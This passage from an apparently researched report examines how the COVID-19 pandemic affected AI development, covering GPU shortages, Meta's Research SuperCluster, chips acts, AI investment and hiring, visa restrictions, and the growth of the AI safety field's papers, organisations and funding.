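The shortage then became a surplus. In fiscal 2023 Nvidia took $2.17 billion in charges, largely because it had ordered more gaming and data-centre chips of the A100's generation than it now expected to sell, particularly in China. Lockdowns had reduced sales there, and from the autumn of 2022 new American export rules restricted sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Some American buyers may still have had to wait for A100s, but there was no longer a general shortage.

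The H100 shortage of 2023 was separate from the pandemic chip shortage and followed the success of ChatGPT. According to Nvidia (2024), data-centre revenue was $18.4 billion in the quarter ending January 2024, more than in all of fiscal 2023. The main bottleneck was TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Long waits for H100s in 2023 are therefore poor evidence that the pandemic was still slowing AI.

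### Meta's Research SuperCluster

Meta's AI Research SuperCluster (RSC) is the best-documented case of a company building a large AI cluster during the shortage. Meta, then called Facebook, already had a cluster of 22,000 V100s from 2017. In early 2020 it decided to design a new one from scratch to train models with more than a trillion parameters.

Meta's AI Research SuperCluster project began remotely, with a shared document. According to the company's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), COVID-19 and an industry-wide wafer shortage made it difficult to get chips, GPUs, optical parts and even building materials. Suppliers also had to follow new safety rules when transporting these supplies. George Niznik, a sourcing manager at Meta, said the pandemic and chip shortage "hit at precisely the wrong moment in time", as quoted in Peckham's *Facebook Parent Meta's New AI Supercomputer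 Will Be 'World's Fastest'* (2022). Even so, the team had a working cluster after about a year and a half.

By January 2022 the RSC had 6,080 A100s, and Meta planned to expand it to 16,000. Meta said in one part of its announcement that the full cluster would be ready by mid-2022, but in another that it would add the GPUs "through 2022". Peckham reported a target of around July.

Meta (2023) announced on 18 May 2023 that the cluster was complete. That was about ten months after the July target, or four and a half months after the end of 2022. The actual delay may have been shorter, because Meta did not say when it finished the work.

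No source attributes any specific part of this gap to supply problems. In January 2022 Meta told Peckham that it had managed the first phase's supply problems and that construction was going according to plan. The May 2023 announcement mentions no delay or shortage. Data Center Dynamics reported that remote work and scarce components had delayed the RSC, but that article appeared when only the first phase was complete. Meta's own announcement described the difficulties but named no missed deadline.

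A shortage could still have delayed the second phase in the first half of 2022, when Nvidia's lead times were long. It is less likely to explain a delay at the end of that year, when Nvidia had too many A100-generation chips. Network equipment might have remained scarce for longer, or Meta might have slowed the project for its own reasons.

The gap probably did not stop Meta from training large models. The 6,080 GPUs of the first phase, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could have repeated PaLM's training in about 38 days. Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA, the language model it published in February 2023, in 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, a third as many as the first phase had. But many projects shared the cluster, so the missing GPUs may have meant fewer experiments or longer waits for each team.

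Remote work does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research and Supporting Large-Scale Model Training* (2023), by Meta engineers Saladi and Bray, describes how a small team in several locations built and ran the full cluster. Some of the work still required people on site, and Meta has not published enough detail to show whether lockdowns slowed that work.

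### Comparison with other supercomputers

Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a national laboratory in California, had 6,159 A100s, about as many as the first phase of the RSC. The laboratory inaugurated it in May 2021, about eight months before Meta announced the RSC. At least one customer could therefore get around 6,000 A100s during the shortage, although the laboratory had planned the machine and chosen its suppliers before the pandemic.

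Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with about 14,000 A100s, is closer in size to the completed RSC. As of January 2022, its operator, Cineca, was due to launch the GPU part that month, according to Peckham, but the inauguration took place in November. A shortage of common parts could explain why both projects fell behind in 2022, but Leonardo also needed a new data centre, and large public supercomputers often run late.

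A supercomputer's late completion is weak evidence that the pandemic delayed it. Aurora, for example, an American supercomputer that relied on new Intel processors, was originally due in 2018, so it was already behind schedule before COVID-19. Intel later had trouble developing and manufacturing the processors. A shortage of parts may have added to the delay.

Nvidia built a cluster called Selene in the spring of 2020, when many offices were closed. A small crew installed its first 2,240 A100s in less than a month. This shows that a large cluster could be assembled during lockdowns. But Nvidia had first claim on its own chips, and the worst of the chip shortage came later.

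### The chips acts

The shortage helped persuade governments to subsidise new factories. In August 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research. But the idea was older than the shortage. Congress had authorised a subsidy programme in January 2021, before the shortage was at its worst, and supporters were already worried about competition with China and dependence on factories in Taiwan. The shortage probably made it easier to get the money approved, because it made the risk visible to voters and carmakers.

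The European Commission proposed its own chips act in February 2022, and the law took effect in September 2023. It aimed to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030, with €43 billion in public investment. The Commission directly controlled only about €4.5 billion of that, and most of the rest depended on national governments. By early 2026 it had approved €13.75 billion in state aid under the act, while the United States had awarded $33.7 billion in grants by January 2025.

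The European act was poorly suited to the shortage that prompted it. European carmakers and industrial companies mostly need mature-node chips, but the Commission concentrated on leading-edge ones. The EU's auditors found that the Commission had skipped a full impact assessment because of the urgency after the pandemic. They also considered the EU very unlikely to reach its 20 percent target, since the Commission itself forecast 11.7 percent. In July 2025 Intel cancelled a factory in Germany that would have been the act's largest project.

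More leading-edge factories could eventually increase the supply of AI processors, so the shortage could have sped up AI in the long run, but any such effect came after the pandemic. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and later received American subsidies for it. Volume production began there in late 2024, more than two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

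## Investment, hiring and closed borders

Investment in AI kept growing in the first year of the pandemic and roughly doubled in the second. The funding collapse that Hwang feared did not happen, but governments and central banks were spending heavily to prevent one. Employers in the United States advertised fewer AI jobs in 2020, then more than ever in 2021. Closed borders kept many foreign students out of American universities. This probably did little harm to AI research, though the effects would last into the mid-2020s.

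### Money invested in AI

Global investment in AI rose 40 percent in 2020, compared with about 12 percent in 2019, according to *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021) from Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the AI Index. The total covers private investment in companies, public share offerings, minority stakes, and mergers and acquisitions.

Acquisitions account for more than half of the 2020 increase. In the AI Index data, they grew from $8.5 billion to $18.9 billion, partly because Nvidia bought Mellanox for about $7 billion and Capgemini bought Altran, an engineering consultancy. The companies had announced both deals in 2019, before the pandemic. An acquisition pays a company's previous owners, so it doesn't necessarily fund new research. Private investment is more likely to fund research, and it rose by only 9.3 percent in 2020, after rising 5.7 percent in 2019.

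The figures for these years have since changed because the data supplier, NetBase Quid, keeps adding companies to its database. The table uses the later figures from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023).

| Year | Total investment | Change | Private investment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $79.6 billion | – | $43.1 billion | – |
| 2019 | $95.6 billion | +20% | $55.1 billion | +28% |
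| 2020 | $146.7 billion | +54% | $61.6 billion | +12% |
| 2021 | $276.1 billion | +88% | $125.4 billion | +103% |
| 2022 | $189.6 billion | -31% | $91.9 billion | -27% |

In these figures, growth in private investment slowed in 2020, whereas in the original figures it sped up. If private investment would otherwise have kept growing by 28 percent a year, it was six or seven months behind that trend in 2020, 16 months ahead in 2021 and 11 months behind in 2022. Companies received $279 billion over the three years, almost exactly what 28 percent growth would have produced. But private investment had grown by an average of nearly 50 percent a year between 2013 and 2019, and the three-year total was more than a quarter below what that pace would have produced.

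A single deal can also shift the yearly totals. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) counts Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, towards 2021, while the next edition counts it towards 2022. The purchase was slightly larger than the whole rise in AI investment first reported for 2020.

Most of the new private money in 2021 went into large deals. The number of funding rounds worth at least $100 million rose from 97 to 250, while the number below $50 million barely changed. The number of AI companies receiving their first funding fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 762 in 2020, and fell slightly again in 2021. This decline had begun before the pandemic, so lockdowns can explain at most part of it.

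These figures are a poor measure of the money behind the largest models. The biggest private AI investment of 2022 was $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. Anthropic, which develops large language models, raised $580 million. The figures also leave out what Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on their own research, which paid for many of the record-setting training runs.

### How the rescue reached AI companies

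On 15 March 2020 the US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to between 0 and 0.25 percent, citing the coronavirus. It kept the rate there for two years. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion that March and another of $1.9 trillion a year later.

Low interest rates make young technology companies more attractive because most of their profits lie far in the future. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $74 today if investors want a return of 3 percent a year, and about $91 if they want 1 percent. Safe bonds also pay little when rates are low, which pushes investors towards riskier assets.

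The timing fits the idea that low interest rates increased AI investment. Private investment in AI doubled while rates were near zero and fell in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised its rate above 4 percent. But nobody has measured how much of the 2021 investment was due to low rates, and they can't be the whole explanation. American venture capital investment fell by more than a third in 2009, even though the Federal Reserve had already cut its rate to near zero.

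Unlike the financial crisis, the pandemic greatly increased demand for online services. People worked, shopped and entertained themselves at home, and companies that sold advertising or computing power did very well. Annual profit at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $34 billion in 2019 to $40 billion in 2020 and $76 billion in 2021.

There is good evidence that the pandemic's surge in online activity led at least one large AI developer to spend more. When Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that he had increased investment because he expected the surge to last. He did not say how much of that spending had gone to AI.

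Alphabet was more cautious at first. In April 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the company would slow its hiring for the rest of the year. Research and development spending had grown by 21 percent in 2019 but grew by only 6 percent in 2020, which put it about eight months behind its earlier trend. Growth recovered to 14 percent in 2021 and 25 percent in 2022, but spending did not catch up with that trend. The budget covers everything from phones to self-driving cars, so spending on AI research may have grown faster or slower than the total.

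The pandemic also led some companies to buy more AI. Kahn (2021), in *Money is pouring in to A.I.-assisted drug discovery*, links higher AI spending to remote work, supply-chain problems, the growth of online shopping and the need to run factories with fewer people. The pandemic was probably also a direct cause of the rise in drug-discovery investment.

Government support is the most important confounder in the evidence on money and jobs, because no comparable country or period had the pandemic without a rescue. If private AI investment had fallen by 37 percent in 2020, about as much as American venture capital did in 2009, it would have been nearly three years behind a trend of 28 percent annual growth. The investment figures therefore show only that AI funding can survive a pandemic with a very large government rescue, not that a pandemic doesn't threaten it.

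The support probably distorted the surveys of working hours and new projects less, because low interest rates did little to help a professor look after children or meet new collaborators. These surveys therefore come closer to measuring the disruption.

### What companies reported

Survey responses suggest that the pandemic had little effect, on average, on companies' AI spending. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 McKinsey survey of 2,395 people. Half said the pandemic had not affected their company's investment in AI, 27 percent reported an increase and slightly under a quarter reported a decrease. In health care and pharmaceuticals, respondents reported increases four times as often as decreases.

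A survey by the publisher O'Reilly Media suggested that companies' use of AI had stalled. Vanian (2021), in *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020*, reports that 26 percent of respondents had AI products that earned revenue and another 35 percent were evaluating or testing AI, both about the same as in 2019. McKinsey found no increase in adoption either, although it had changed the wording of its question since 2019.

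These results are compatible because spending can rise without adoption rising. A bank that already uses AI can double its budget without changing the share of companies that use AI, and a retailer that postpones its first AI project does not add to that share. Rachel Roumeliotis, a vice president at O'Reilly, told Vanian that some companies had delayed such projects: "The nice-to-haves were maybe slowed down."

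O'Reilly's flat result may also be partly due to a change in who answered the survey. It had three times as many respondents as the previous one, and Roumeliotis thought many of the new ones might only have been starting to use AI. If so, the total would not have shown progress at the earlier respondents' companies.

McKinsey asked directly about the pandemic's effect, which is an advantage, but managers could only guess what their companies would have spent without the pandemic. The survey also counts small and large users of AI equally. Neither survey provides much evidence about the largest models, because most of these companies bought AI rather than developed it. By 2021, 56 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their companies used AI, up from 50 percent in 2020, so any pause in adoption was short.

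### Job postings and hiring

American employers advertised 300,999 AI jobs in 2020, down from 325,724 in 2019. The AI Index reports a fall of 8.2 percent, but the two totals imply 7.6 percent. AI jobs also fell as a share of all American job postings, so demand for AI skills fell by more than demand for workers in general.

AI's share of US job postings fell for the first time in six years, according to Stanford HAI's full AI Index report. HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) overstates this as the country's first drop in AI hiring ever, but postings are not hires. LinkedIn, which tracks when its members change jobs, found that the rate of AI hiring rose in 2020 in all 14 countries studied, including the United States. Employers may have filled more of the jobs they advertised or hired people without posting a job. The measured hiring rate may also have risen because more LinkedIn members added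 AI skills to their profiles.

Brynjolfsson, who helps oversee the AI Index, suggested to Stanford HAI that postings fell because the American market was more mature than others. Hiring for a new technology tends to rise quickly and then level off, and the United States started early. But the state figures in the Index's 2022 edition add up to about 404,000 AI postings in 2021, 34 percent more than in 2020. A maturing market would be unlikely to rebound that quickly, so the pandemic is a better explanation for the dip. Quarterly counts on Foretell also show strong demand for machine-learning skills by early 2021.

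In 2021, job postings were 24 percent above their 2019 level, having grown by an average of 11 percent a year. Whether they had caught up depends on how fast they would have grown without the pandemic. If that rate was 25 percent a year, they were still about a year behind.

But a year's delay in job postings means a much shorter delay in research, because most AI staff already had jobs. Suppose a company's research staff normally grows by 27 percent a year, the rate Page and Heston estimated for five large companies, and its hiring falls in proportion to the fall in job postings:

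| Shortfall in hiring for one year | Research staff at the end of the year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent, the fall from 2019 | 1.6 percent below trend | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 26 percent, compared with growth of 25 percent | 5.5 percent below trend | almost 3 months |

The calculation ignores people who leave and uses postings to measure hiring. LinkedIn's figures suggest that this makes hiring look worse than it was. The calculation also assumes that postings for researchers fell as much as other postings. The count includes any job that asks for at least one AI skill, from deep learning to programming factory robots, so most of these postings were probably not for researchers. The fall in hiring in 2020 was therefore too small and too short to explain a delay of six months to a year in AI papers.

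Technology companies then hired very quickly. Meta's workforce grew from about 45,000 at the end of 2019 to 72,000 at the end of 2021, and Alphabet's from about 119,000 to 157,000. These figures cover all staff, but the growth would have let both companies make up for research positions left unfilled in 2020.

The 2023 AI Index reports that AI hiring rates in many countries peaked around 2020, then dropped and stabilised. That edition measures AI hiring relative to hiring in general, so the drop does not necessarily contradict the boom. In 2020 most other employers had cut back, which made even modest AI hiring look strong. When other employers resumed hiring in 2021, the measure could fall even while companies were taking on more AI staff.

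The boom ended in 2022, as interest rates rose and demand for online services fell back toward normal. Meta and Amazon began large layoffs that November, and Microsoft and Alphabet announced theirs in January 2023. Most of the people laid off were not AI researchers. The layoffs also came too late to explain the weak growth in AI papers in 2021 and early 2022, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before they began. If the layoffs slowed AI at all, they did so after the pandemic's main disruptions, and the success of ChatGPT soon gave the same companies a reason to hire AI staff again.

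### The end of Uber AI Labs

Uber AI Labs, created in 2016, is the clearest case of an AI research group closing because of the pandemic. Uber's rides business fell by 80 percent in April 2020, according to Fortune (2020). On 18 May the company announced 3,000 layoffs, on top of 3,700 earlier that month, and said it would close the lab.

Fox Business' *Uber cuts 3,000 more jobs, shuts 45 offices in coronavirus crunch* lists Uber's AI laboratory among the noncore businesses the company was giving up. "We have decided to refocus our efforts on our core," the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote to employees in a letter quoted by Fortune (2020). The laboratory was small and separate from Uber's much larger self-driving car group, which Uber later sold to the start-up Aurora.

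Uber's decision was the kind of cut to speculative research that Hwang worried about. The laboratory was known for work on neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by a process modelled on natural selection, and on systems that explore without being told what to look for.

After Uber closed the laboratory, several of its researchers, including Kenneth Stanley, joined OpenAI. In February 2021 *Nature* published a paper on Go-Explore, a method the group had developed at Uber for video games in which rewards are rare. The group probably lost some months of research because of the closure, but it also led experienced people to join a company that was developing large language models.

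One group can't show what usually happened to researchers who lost their jobs. Stanley and his colleagues were well known and looked for work when other AI companies were still hiring. Less experienced researchers may have had more trouble, and fewer jobs would have been available if several large laboratories had closed at once.

### Visas and foreign students

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. In 2019 foreign students earned 64.3 percent of new AI doctorates in North America, and more than 80 percent of those graduates stayed to work in the United States.

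On 20 March 2020 the State Department suspended routine visa services at its embassies and consulates. In June President Donald Trump suspended entry until the end of the year for most people with new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. He later extended the ban to March 2021. It did not apply to people already in the United States, so companies could keep the foreign researchers they had but found it harder to bring in new ones.

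Student visas were exempt from the June ban, but consulates still had to process the applications. The United States issued about 364,000 of the main type of student visa in the fiscal year ending September 2019 and only 111,000 in the following year. The number of new international students fell by 46 percent in the 2020–21 academic year, according to the Institute of International Education's yearly count. It rose by 80 percent the next year, almost back to its earlier level.

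The number in 2021 was slightly below normal, when it should have been well above if most of the missing students had waited just a year. Many had probably gone elsewhere, waited longer or given up. Some would have studied in countries such as Canada or Britain instead of the United States, so they were not lost to AI research.

In May 2020 Trump also barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government linked to China's military, a restriction that had little to do with the pandemic. The order remained in force after the borders reopened, so a later fall in the number of Chinese AI researchers in the United States would not necessarily be a delayed effect of COVID-19.

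American computer science departments awarded slightly fewer AI doctorates in 2020 than in 2019, according to the 2022 AI Index. Doctorates in AI and machine learning fell from 286 to 277, and those in robotics and computer vision fell from 91 to 83. The foreign share of new AI doctorates in North America fell to 60.5 percent. The number of new graduates who took jobs abroad rose from 19 to 32, possibly because of the visa restrictions, but the numbers are too small to tell.

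The figures cover the academic year that ended in 2020, so most of these students had nearly finished before the lockdowns. Someone who could not start a doctorate in autumn 2020 would usually have graduated in 2025 or 2026.

By a rough estimate, the loss was small. The Council of Graduate Schools found that the number of new foreign doctoral students at American universities fell by about a quarter in autumn 2020. If the same was true in AI, where about 60 percent of graduates come from abroad, that year's intake was about 15 percent smaller. Since five or six intakes are enrolled at once, the total number of AI doctoral students would have been about 3 percent lower. If that number was growing as fast as research staff at the five large companies, the shortfall would equal a delay of about six weeks.

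The estimate could be too low if the missing students were unusually able, or if AI programmes lost more foreign students than other programmes. It also leaves out visiting researchers and the experienced staff companies could not bring in. But some students began their American degrees online from home, and others joined research groups in countries that were easier to enter.

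## Growth of the AI safety field

Between 2019 and 2022, the number of AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences grew fivefold and the number of organisations doing technical safety research tripled, while the total number of AI papers fell below its earlier trend. The success of GPT-3 and an inflow of money explain safety's apparent gain on capabilities work better than the pandemic does, though some people had hoped a crisis would bring such a gain. The field was also so small that a year's delay might not show up in its yearly figures.

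### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
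|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |

The jump in 2020 came too early to be mainly an effect of the pandemic. Of the papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted that year, 48 percent were at ICLR and ICML, whose submission deadlines fell before the lockdowns outside China. Safety's share was similar at all three conferences, so about 12 of the 26 safety papers were probably submitted before those lockdowns. The rest were submitted to NeurIPS in June 2020, but work on most of them had probably begun before the lockdowns too.

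The 2021 conferences are a better test, because authors submitted to all three between October 2020 and May 2021. The share of papers on safety fell from 0.71 to 0.66 percent. If it had stayed the same, there would have been 33 safety papers instead of 31.

A difference of two papers is too small to be meaningful, and a much larger effect could also have gone undetected. Counts this small vary so much by chance that the change from 2020 to 2021 is consistent with anything from a 30 percent fall in safety research to a doubling. Safety papers grew by an average of 57 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. At that rate, a delay would have to be at least about 14 months long to be detectable in the 2021 count.

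The classification also depends on what counts as safety. From 2020 to 2022 the largest topic was adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Many researchers work on this without concern about catastrophic risks. A model that classifies old abstracts using 2026 ideas of safety may also miss papers that used different terms. Workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work, are not included.

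### A fall in papers from safety organisations

The strongest evidence that the pandemic harmed safety research is a drop in published papers. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers work on transformative AI (AI that would change society profoundly), lists 73 technical papers from safety-focused organisations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020. Output fell at the largest contributors, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI (2020) mentions in its annual progress report that most of its people had been forced to work from home.

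Conference papers account for most of the drop, as they probably did in the Toronto count of AI publications. The compilers suggested the pandemic as one possible cause but said they had no convincing explanation. Papers on governance, forecasting and other non-technical questions did not decline, and conference papers on these subjects increased, although lockdowns should have affected both technical and non-technical researchers.

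The drop also shrinks when the count is broader. Technical papers from all organisations, including those without a safety focus, fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, which could easily be chance. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161. However, a blog post usually contains less research than a paper, and the compilers collected posts haphazardly.

Missing papers probably explain much of the fall from 73 to 50. The compilers found papers mainly by asking organisations for lists and by searching review articles, and both methods work badly for the most recent year. If the whole fall were real, it would put a field that normally grew by 21 percent a year about three years behind its trend. A loss that large would be very surprising, because the researchers mostly needed just a laptop to work.

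A similar problem affected a later paper, *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022). It used the bibliography as one starting point for a larger collection of work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The number of arXiv preprints in the collection seemed to fall in recent years, but the paper's forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, calls the fall spurious.

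Kirchner and colleagues had added only papers they were sure about, so they suspected they had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite, then ran it on arXiv's AI category. When they included papers that scored above 75 percent, the decline became a rapid increase. The cutoff was partly a judgement call, but the correction shows how easily a bibliography can produce a false decline in its latest years.

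By Kirchner and colleagues' count, the number of alignment papers and posts grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to a rate of more than 400 a year in 2022, an average increase of over 80 percent a year. Part of this growth came from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that opened in 2018 and made it easy to publish short pieces. Posts there increased much faster than preprints.

Newer databases don't show clearly what happened in 2020. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a collection of nearly 4,000 papers, but its creator is certain that some are missing, especially from 2020 and 2021. A count based on it would therefore understate research during the pandemic's first two years.

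The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* defines the field far more broadly. It counts 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, about a fifth of the world total. The three main conferences accepted only 585 safety papers in those six years. American output grew by 66 percent over the period and Chinese output by 365 percent, but the published figures don't show how much of that growth came during the pandemic.

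### Organisations and staff

People working on safety are harder to count than papers because many of them have other duties. A 2025 count found 70 organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff. Another 45 organisations worked on policy, forecasting or advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. The number of technical staff grew by an average of 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2025, slowly until about 2020 and then much faster.

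These staff estimates can't show whether hiring slowed during the lockdowns. The published table gives each organisation a founding year and a single staff figure, with no headcounts for the years between. An earlier version of the analysis, from 2022, assumed that each organisation's staff had grown in a straight line from zero, so an organisation that hired nobody in 2020 would still appear to have grown that year.

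The founding dates are more informative. The table below groups the organisations by founding date and leaves out a duplicate entry for the research group Apart. Some entries are university groups or individual researchers.

| Founded | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 3 | 9 |
| 2020–2022 | 26 | 8 |
| 2023–September 2025 | 30 | 20 |

Of the 26 technical organisations, three were founded in 2020, nine in 2021 and 14 in 2022. The list probably exaggerates the increase because it dates from 2025, when groups that had closed were easier to overlook. Ought, for example, appears among the safety organisations in the bibliography from the start of the pandemic but not in the 2025 list. Some short-lived groups from before 2020 are probably missing too.

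Critics of the 2025 count pointed out that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, so it leaves out many academics who do the same work. One critic, who worked at CHAI, estimated that CHAI had 18 technical FTEs, while the table listed 10. The count also overstates some numbers, because some of the policy institutes on the list spend only part of their time on the risks of advanced AI.

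Estimates made at the time also suggest rapid growth, from about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017 to 50 in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021 and between 100 and 300 in 2022. But different people made these estimates using different definitions, and the figure of 300 came from a more thorough search. An increase from 50 to 300 in two years would mean the field more than doubled each year, which probably overstates its growth.

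### Workshops and online programmes

The pandemic interrupted one of the main ways people entered the field. Since 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on the risks of advanced AI, had helped run about nine workshops a year for computer scientists. At each one, around 15 people spent four days at a house in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, discussing AI risk and ways to reason about it.

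MIRI paused these workshops because of COVID-19, removing about 135 places a year. If one participant in 20 would have taken up full-time safety work, the field would have lost 13 or 14 people over a two-year pause, a serious loss when there were perhaps 50 technical researchers worldwide. However, some of those people would have entered the field another way, and the true proportion could be much lower than one in 20.

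MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* workshops did not resume when travel became easy again. According to a notice on their web page, MIRI was not planning any as of 2023. Its research plans had also changed by then, so the pandemic is a better explanation for the interruption than for the end of the series.

Other programmes moved online quickly. A technical safety "unconference", where participants set the programme, had been planned for Blackpool (*Web-TAISU*, 2020). It took place by video from 13 to 17 May 2020, with much the same format and shorter days. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, also ran online. Kirchner and colleagues compiled their collection of alignment research at the sixth camp.

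Online programmes suited a field whose few experienced researchers lived mostly around San Francisco, Oxford and London. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, began mentoring two newcomers in 2020, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, and both published work that year. He later mentored the first scholars of SERI MATS, which started at the end of 2021 and pairs newcomers with established safety researchers. It had about 31 fellows by the summer of 2022. In the conference data up to 2026, MATS is the lead organisation on more safety papers than any other organisation.

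Video calls were a poorer substitute for informal training. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, relied on casual contact more than formal management, and an outside reviewer suspected in late 2020 that its scholars programme had suffered. But starting in 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty also stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, for reasons unrelated to the virus.

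### MIRI's move out of Berkeley

MIRI offers the most detailed account of how lockdowns affected a safety organisation, and much of it is favourable. In March 2020, many of its researchers moved to quieter, more rural areas, where they lived and worked together in quarantine groups. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports "surprisingly large benefits" from this arrangement. Researchers felt they got feedback sooner, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most and changed direction faster.

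The largest change of direction was MIRI's decision to give up the research it had been most excited about since 2017. MIRI had been looking for a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on standard machine learning. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the project had largely failed. He gave possible reasons, including mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the problem and flaws in the theory, but did not blame the pandemic.

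MIRI's staff judged their own productivity, and they had good reason to like living with friends in the countryside. They also had few results to show for the year. If the new arrangement helped them abandon a failing project sooner, that was useful, but any count of results would show it as a loss. MIRI kept most of its research private, so counting papers would reveal neither the failure nor any improvement.

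MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 but spent slightly more than $7.4 million. The extra spending went mostly to relocation and precautions against the virus. MIRI could respond to a lockdown by moving because it had patient donors and no laboratory.

### Time spent on the virus

Several organisations that worked on AI policy or catastrophic risks turned some of their attention to COVID-19. At the White House's request, CSET coordinated the release of CORD-19, a dataset of coronavirus papers that software could search. *FLI April, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) presented pandemic resources from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. Cambridge researchers wrote about how to use AI ethically in an emergency, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*.

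Many safety researchers read and write on the discussion site LessWrong, where the virus was a major topic by mid-February 2020. In May, Naik (2020) thought that its users had moved on from the subject reasonably well once everyone else was paying attention, though they still spent quite a lot of time on it.

These diversions probably did little to reduce safety research. They mainly involved non-technical researchers, whose output of papers did not fall in 2020. The bibliography shows a fall in technical papers, but technical researchers had less to contribute to the pandemic response. Some of the pandemic work was also close to the organisations' usual subject, since it dealt with governments that had prepared badly for a known danger.

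### Money for safety work

Donors continued to fund safety research in 2020. Yearly totals for the field are hard to establish because grants often cover several years and companies seldom report how much they spend on safety. For example, the accounts of MIRI, a well-known safety organisation, show that by December 2020 it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and roughly $1.1 million from others. The total was about $6.4 million, around $1 million less than MIRI spent.

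In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.1 million over two years. In April 2020 it added $7.7 million over another two years, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Large grants take months to prepare, so the foundation probably began preparing this one before the lockdowns, but it did not withdraw the money when markets fell.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, according to doc.surf. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and offered large grants for work on catastrophic risks, including AI. It ended that November, when the exchange collapsed.

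The pandemic may have helped safety research by making these donors richer. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, while interest rates were near zero. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also held much of his wealth in technology shares. If the economic response to the pandemic contributed to these gains, it indirectly funded some safety research that might not otherwise have happened.

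This benefit would have come from the response to the pandemic, not from any slowdown in AI. The same cheap money also paid for capabilities work, in far larger amounts. Private investment in AI was $61.6 billion in 2020, more than 8,000 times MIRI's budget. Including the rest of the safety field would not change the comparison much.

### Why so many organisations appeared

Anthropic, the largest of the new organisations, grew out of a disagreement about how to develop AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021. Amodei later said the group strongly believed that models would keep improving as they got larger, but that size alone would not make them safe. Their main evidence that larger models would keep improving was GPT-3, which several of them had helped to build.

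Paul Christiano also left OpenAI, in January 2021, and soon founded the Alignment Research Center. He said he wanted to concentrate on theoretical questions in alignment. Neither man gave the pandemic as his reason for leaving. Lockdowns may have made it easier to resign, but there is no evidence that this affected either decision.

Redwood Research, which does experimental safety work, may be loosely connected to the lockdowns. One of its founders, Buck Shlegeris, had worked at MIRI, and some of MIRI's staff left when it changed research direction in 2020. MIRI thought that having staff live together had helped it make that decision sooner. But the research it dropped had been disappointing before the pandemic, so MIRI might have dropped it in 2021 anyway.

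Departures from OpenAI explain only part of the growth. In the 2025 table, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center together have 44 FTEs, about a sixth of the total for technical organisations founded from 2020 to 2022. Some of their first employees had also worked on safety at OpenAI, so hiring them did not add anyone to the field.

New donors explain the number of organisations better, though not fully. More than half of the technical organisations founded from 2020 to 2022 started in 2022, when money was easiest to get. But the donors also supported policy and governance, and the number of new non-technical organisations did not rise until 2023. Founders also started 10 technical organisations in 2023 and 15 in 2024, after FTX had collapsed.

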